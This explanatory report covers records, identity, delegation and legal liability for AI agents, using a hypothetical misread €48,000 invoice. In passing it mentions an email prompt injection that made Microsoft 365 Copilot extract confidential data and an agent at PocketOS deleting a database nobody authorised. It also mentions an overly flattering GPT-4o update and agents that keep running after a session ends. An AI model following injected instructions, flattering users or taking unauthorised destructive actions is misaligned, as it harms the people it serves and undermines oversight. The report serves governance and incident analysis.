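| Approval by a person | People miss many harmful actions, but fewer when they see the relevant history |
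| Redundant agents | Results vary by task, and models share errors |
| Complete logs | In one experiment, GPT-4o found the failed step in 30% of cases with a complete trace and 17% with outputs only |
| Detecting gradual changes in an agent's behaviour | Henderson and Nagpal recommend it but report no test |

Least privilege has the strongest support, although no experiment has measured how much useful work companies would lose by applying it strictly. That loss matters because companies often grant broad access for convenience. In the agencies' procurement scenario, the organisation gave its agent access to the financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction".

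## Records, identity and legal responsibility up to December 2026

Payment limits and checks against purchase orders reduce losses, but some wrong payments will still go through. Suppose the supplier in the invoice example goes bankrupt before it returns the extra €43,200. The company then needs to know what went wrong and whether anyone else has to cover the loss. It needs records to answer either question, and somebody must have decided to keep them before the payment.

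### What an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods that investigators use in aviation and other safety-critical industries. They look for causes in three places. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent observed, understood, decided or did. (The term doesn't imply a human-like mind.)

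All three could lie behind the misread invoice. Perhaps the reader's developer switched to a new model that week, the scan was faint, and the reader overlooked the decimal point. Each possibility takes different evidence, and several companies may hold it. Suppose the company runs the orchestrator, the checker and the payment agent itself, but buys the reader from a software firm, which pays a third company for the model:

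| Question | Record needed | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the reader receive? | The scan and the full prompt | Software firm |
| Which model read it? | Exact version and settings | Software firm, model provider |
| Had anything changed? | Change logs for the model, instructions and code | Software firm, model provider |
| What did the checker approve? | The orchestrator's message and the checker's reply | The company |
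| What did the payment agent ask for? | The tool call and its result | The company, the bank |
| Who allowed it? | The credential, and a record of who granted it | The bank, the company |

Change logs matter because developers don't always foresee what an update will do. An April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o too flattering. OpenAI later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together. An investigator who knew only the model's name would have had no reason to suspect the update.

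Investigators can test an explanation by rerunning the invoice, but one rerun proves very little. If the invoice reader misreads this invoice 2% of the time, 20 reruns have only a 33% chance of reproducing the error, and it takes 149 to reach 95%. The reruns also need the same model version, settings and surrounding code, which the developers may have replaced by then. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers give investigators secure access to these after a serious incident. Without them, investigators can still use the log to prove that the reader returned €48,000, but they can't test explanations of why it did.

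### Logs in different companies

Agents can automatically keep detailed records of their own activity, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts as an advantage over people who act on someone's behalf. But each company involved usually sees only part of an agent's run. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tool's provider knows only about the outputs that reach its own service. If an agent pays an invoice, for example, the bank knows that it was asked to send €48,000 but hasn't seen the invoice.

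Combining the logs is difficult. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no standard ensures that the logs of different organisations agree with one another or even have compatible formats. If the software firm and the company number their runs differently, and the reader processed 300 invoices that day, an investigator may struggle to match the faulty reading with the payment. A shared reference number that travels with each request would help if every company recorded it.

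Outsiders have even less information. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. The public advisories described what happened, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from them whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as suspicious and followed them anyway, two failures that would need different fixes.

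Privacy is a bigger problem than storage when a company keeps complete logs. At five megabytes per invoice, a company that processes 1,000 invoices a month would accumulate 120 gigabytes in two years, which is cheap to store. But a trace of this payment contains the supplier's bank details and the names of staff, and an agent that uses a browser may record whatever else is on the screen. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing only redacted logs and keeping complete ones for investigators. They would keep logs for a short default period, and longer if an incident needs investigation or the agent can make purchases.

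The default retention period can easily be too short. In 2025, Anthropic generally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and both it and OpenAI agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. If the company discovers the overpayment in its quarterly accounts, the model provider may have already deleted its record. Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs, but did not recommend adopting them immediately because they first wanted more work on how the measures would affect privacy and the concentration of power.

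### Whose authority an agent acts on

If a company's payment agent uses a clerk's login, the bank records the agent's payments under the clerk's name. The company also can't withdraw the agent's access without locking the clerk out, or give the agent a lower spending limit than the clerk's.

Giving the agent a separate identity solves only part of the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which every agent in a chain has a valid credential but no record connects the final action with a task that a person authorised. According to the paper, this is more dangerous than a request without credentials because it passes every formal check. If the finance director allowed automatic payment only for invoices that match a purchase order, and the orchestrator shortened this to "pay approved invoices", the payment agent would have a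 valid credential but its instructions would omit the director's condition.

*SARC* (2026), a proposal for building governance rules into agent systems, sets out what to record for each tool call. For the invoice payment, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Chain of people and agents | Finance director, orchestrator, payment agent |
| Agent that chose the action | Orchestrator |
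| Agent that carried it out | Payment agent |
| Tool | The bank's payment service |
| Authority common to the whole chain | Pay approved invoices of up to €50,000 |
| Rules checked, with results | Supplier exists: yes. Amount within limit: yes |

The last row would probably help an investigator most, because it shows that no rule compared the amount with the purchase order. A summary such as "the agent decided to pay" would omit all of this and would not show whether a person had delegated the decision, which *SARC* describes as essential for judging whether human oversight worked.

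Payment companies have started to build some of these records into transactions. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a digitally signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. If a clerk reads the invoice and signs a mandate for €4,800, a payment of €48,000 won't match it. But if the orchestrator copies €48,000 from the reader's output into the mandate and the clerk signs without looking, the mandate will be valid for that amount, because a signature can prove who authorised an amount but not that the amount is right.

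*Provable Authority* proposes checking an agent's authority against the same company records that govern employees. Its system would also reserve the money against a total limit before issuing a single-use credential. Otherwise, ten agents could each check a budget, find the same €5,000 remaining, and spend it.

*AI Identity* found no protocol that could prove, at the third or fourth handoff in a chain of delegation, which person had authorised which agent to take which action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a November 2026 review, describes newer proposals for tracking delegation. One of them, VERA, lets a shared agent keep its access as long as one independent authorisation remains. If the purchasing department withdraws its permission, for example, the reader can continue on the accounts department's authority. This avoids needless interruptions, but an investigator would need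 to know which department's permission covered a given invoice.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends unique identifiers for agents, along with credentials that are limited in scope, expire and can't be transferred between agents. It makes developers responsible for building these systems, and deployers (the organisations that use the agents) responsible for configuring them and renewing credentials when the underlying model changes. It also recommends that organisations decide what happens when an agent keeps running after the authorising user's session ends.

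NIST is still working out what to recommend. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. NIST's planned project would adapt existing standards, such as OAuth, which many websites use to give one service limited access to another. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. The project will initially cover agents inside organisations, but not external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the company identify its own payment agent, but not an agent a supplier uses to send invoices.

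*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes using such records to assign legal responsibility. Every action would carry a cryptographic signature, which investigators could trace through the chain of delegation to a master key and the person behind it, without having to settle whether "the same" agent existed from one moment to the next. This is a practical way to find someone who can answer for an action, but an agent with a valid key can still act without permission. The agent at PocketOS had a valid token, but nobody had authorised the deletion.

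### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even complete records may show that many people each contributed a little to a failure, which can make it hard to find anyone who deserves the blame. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, writing about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in the 1990s and warned that people also escape blame by saying the computer was at fault.

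In the invoice example, an engineer at the model provider chose the training data, the software firm chose the model, and a developer at the company didn't send invoices to the checker. The finance director allowed automatic payments. Each can say, with some justification, that the payment would have been correct if somebody else had done a better job.

The blame may then fall on whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its makers, while a person who had little control over the technology takes the blame. If a clerk had clicked "approve" on the €48,000, the company could easily call the failure human error. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment missed a dangerous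 command, so a company that relies on such approvals should expect them to fail, and disciplining the clerk would leave the approval screen unchanged.

One reply to the problem of many hands is that people can assign responsibility in advance, so that nobody has to agree on the cause of a failure or divide the blame afterwards. The law does this when it makes employers answer for their employees' mistakes at work. Before installing the reader, the company and the software firm could agree that the firm pays for misread amounts below €10,000 and the company pays for larger ones, because a clerk should have checked those.

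This is a good way to decide who pays if the payer can reduce the risk, but it doesn't identify the part that needs repair. It can also be unfair, because a large supplier may be able to push the whole risk onto a small customer who can't inspect the product.

### Court rulings and a Californian law

Courts have so far not let companies blame their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. According to another page on Air Canada's website, customers could not apply after completing their trip. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website,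 and ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which requires, among other things, that the customer reasonably relied on a false statement. The tribunal found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. A customer can therefore reasonably rely on model output without checking it, even when the company that runs the model would be careless to do the same.

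Missing records also hurt Air Canada. It cited its contract terms without producing them, so the defence failed. It offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure. However, a small-claims decision about a chatbot has limited weight for agents that move money. The decision also wouldn't help the company with the misread invoice, which was harmed by its own agents.

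On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich similarly held Google directly liable for AI-written search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams, according to *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026). Google had argued that users could check the sources. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) notes that the court also rejected the argument that people know not to trust AI blindly. This case, too, concerned published statements rather than actions.

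The leading 2026 ruling on agents concerns access to a website. Perplexity, an AI company, offers a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon had told the company that Perplexity's AI products weren't welcome, and sued in November 2025 under the main US anti-hacking statute. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, but only the user's browser contacts Amazon. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted an order against Perplexity. It held that the assistant was a tool and that the user was the one accessing Amazon. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

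The court noted "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for agents, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and said it was not creating a new legal regime for them. The result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service. So the ruling doesn't mean that users are liable for every mistake their agents make.

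The case also illustrates that developers have little reason to give their agents identifiers if other companies will use these to block them. Perplexity declined to have its assistant send an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block it.

In 2025, California passed AB 316, which bars the "rogue agent" defence and took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the law, defendants who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has also refused to treat agents as independent actors.

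AB 316 removes one defence but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Under California's Civil Code, defendants can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the company sued the software firm in California, the firm couldn't use the defence that the reader had acted on its own, but it could still argue that the company should have compared the amount with the invoice before paying, and a court might well agree.

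### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes it easier to claim compensation for damage caused by software. It expressly covers software, except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date that an official correction settled in May. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products.

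But the directive covers only damage suffered by natural persons, so companies can't claim for their own losses. The damage must be death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. The €43,200 overpayment appears to fall outside the directive, and so would the deletion of a business database like PocketOS's. If an agent deleted a family's photos, the loss could be covered, though compensation for their sentimental value would depend on national law.

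The rules on evidence address the difficulties that investigators face:

- Once the family has made a plausible case, the agent's developer must disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets.
- If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. An obvious malfunction in ordinary use has the same effect.
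- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the family shows that what it can't prove is likely.

The developer can rebut each presumption, so a detailed trace could help it, for example by showing that the family had told the agent to delete the folder. It is less clear what happens if the developer never kept a trace, since the duty covers only evidence at its disposal. The rule about technical complexity might help the family in that case, but otherwise a developer could benefit from keeping fewer records. The family has three years to claim after it learns of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and generally up to ten years after the product went on the market, so a log kept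 for 30 days could be deleted long before the family claims.

The directive also lets the family claim the full amount from either the developer or the maker of a defective component if both are liable, and the two companies can settle their shares afterwards. The companies can't exclude their liability to the family by contract. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce what they owe, although the family's own fault can. But the component's maker can escape liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the whole product. A model provider might argue, for instance, that the agent's developer let the model delete files without asking for confirmation. No court has yet decided how these rules apply to a model that an agent calls over the internet.

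### Deployer, developer or model provider

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit writes in *Agentic AI Part II* that responsibility for agents is unsettled in the United States. It asks which person or company was best placed to prevent the harm. For agents, there are usually three candidates.

The best argument for holding deployers responsible is that they decide what an agent may do. The company in the invoice example connected the reader to the bank, set the limits and gained from having fewer clerks. Heaton reports that Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that a company would be liable for the same errors if it had hired people to do the work. If the deployer is responsible, outsiders also know whom to approach. But a deployer may be a small firm that can't examine the product or find out how often it fails.

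The agent's developer can examine it. The developer writes the instructions, chooses the model and decides whether the reader must show where on the page it found an amount, so one repair by the developer protects every customer. This is also the usual reason for making manufacturers pay for defective goods. The EU directive takes the same approach, and a company that merely uses someone else's agent isn't normally liable under it. A US court has treated the chatbot Character.AI as a product and let product liability claims against its maker proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability*. But a developer can't foresee everything its customers will connect to the agent.

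Only the model's provider can change how the model behaves for everyone. If the same model misreads faint decimal points in 50 products, each of the 50 developers could add a check, but the provider could train the model to read the decimal points correctly. The provider also knows when it changed the model. However, it doesn't know whether the next page it receives is a €48,000 invoice or a school exercise, so it can't easily judge how much checking is enough.

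Careful companies will still cause some harm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when reasonable care can't remove the risk. Under negligence, the victim gets nothing if everyone took reasonable care. When the victim never chose to use the agent, it seems fairer to make the deployer pay first and let it recover money from the developer or the provider if the records indicate that they were responsible. The deployer controls the agent's permissions and can refuse to buy an agent whose maker won't share its logs.

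The company with the misread invoice chose to use the agents, so its contract with the software firm probably matters most. If the contract caps the firm's liability at a year's fees of €6,000, the company will lose at least €37,200, even if a trace proves that the reader made the first mistake.
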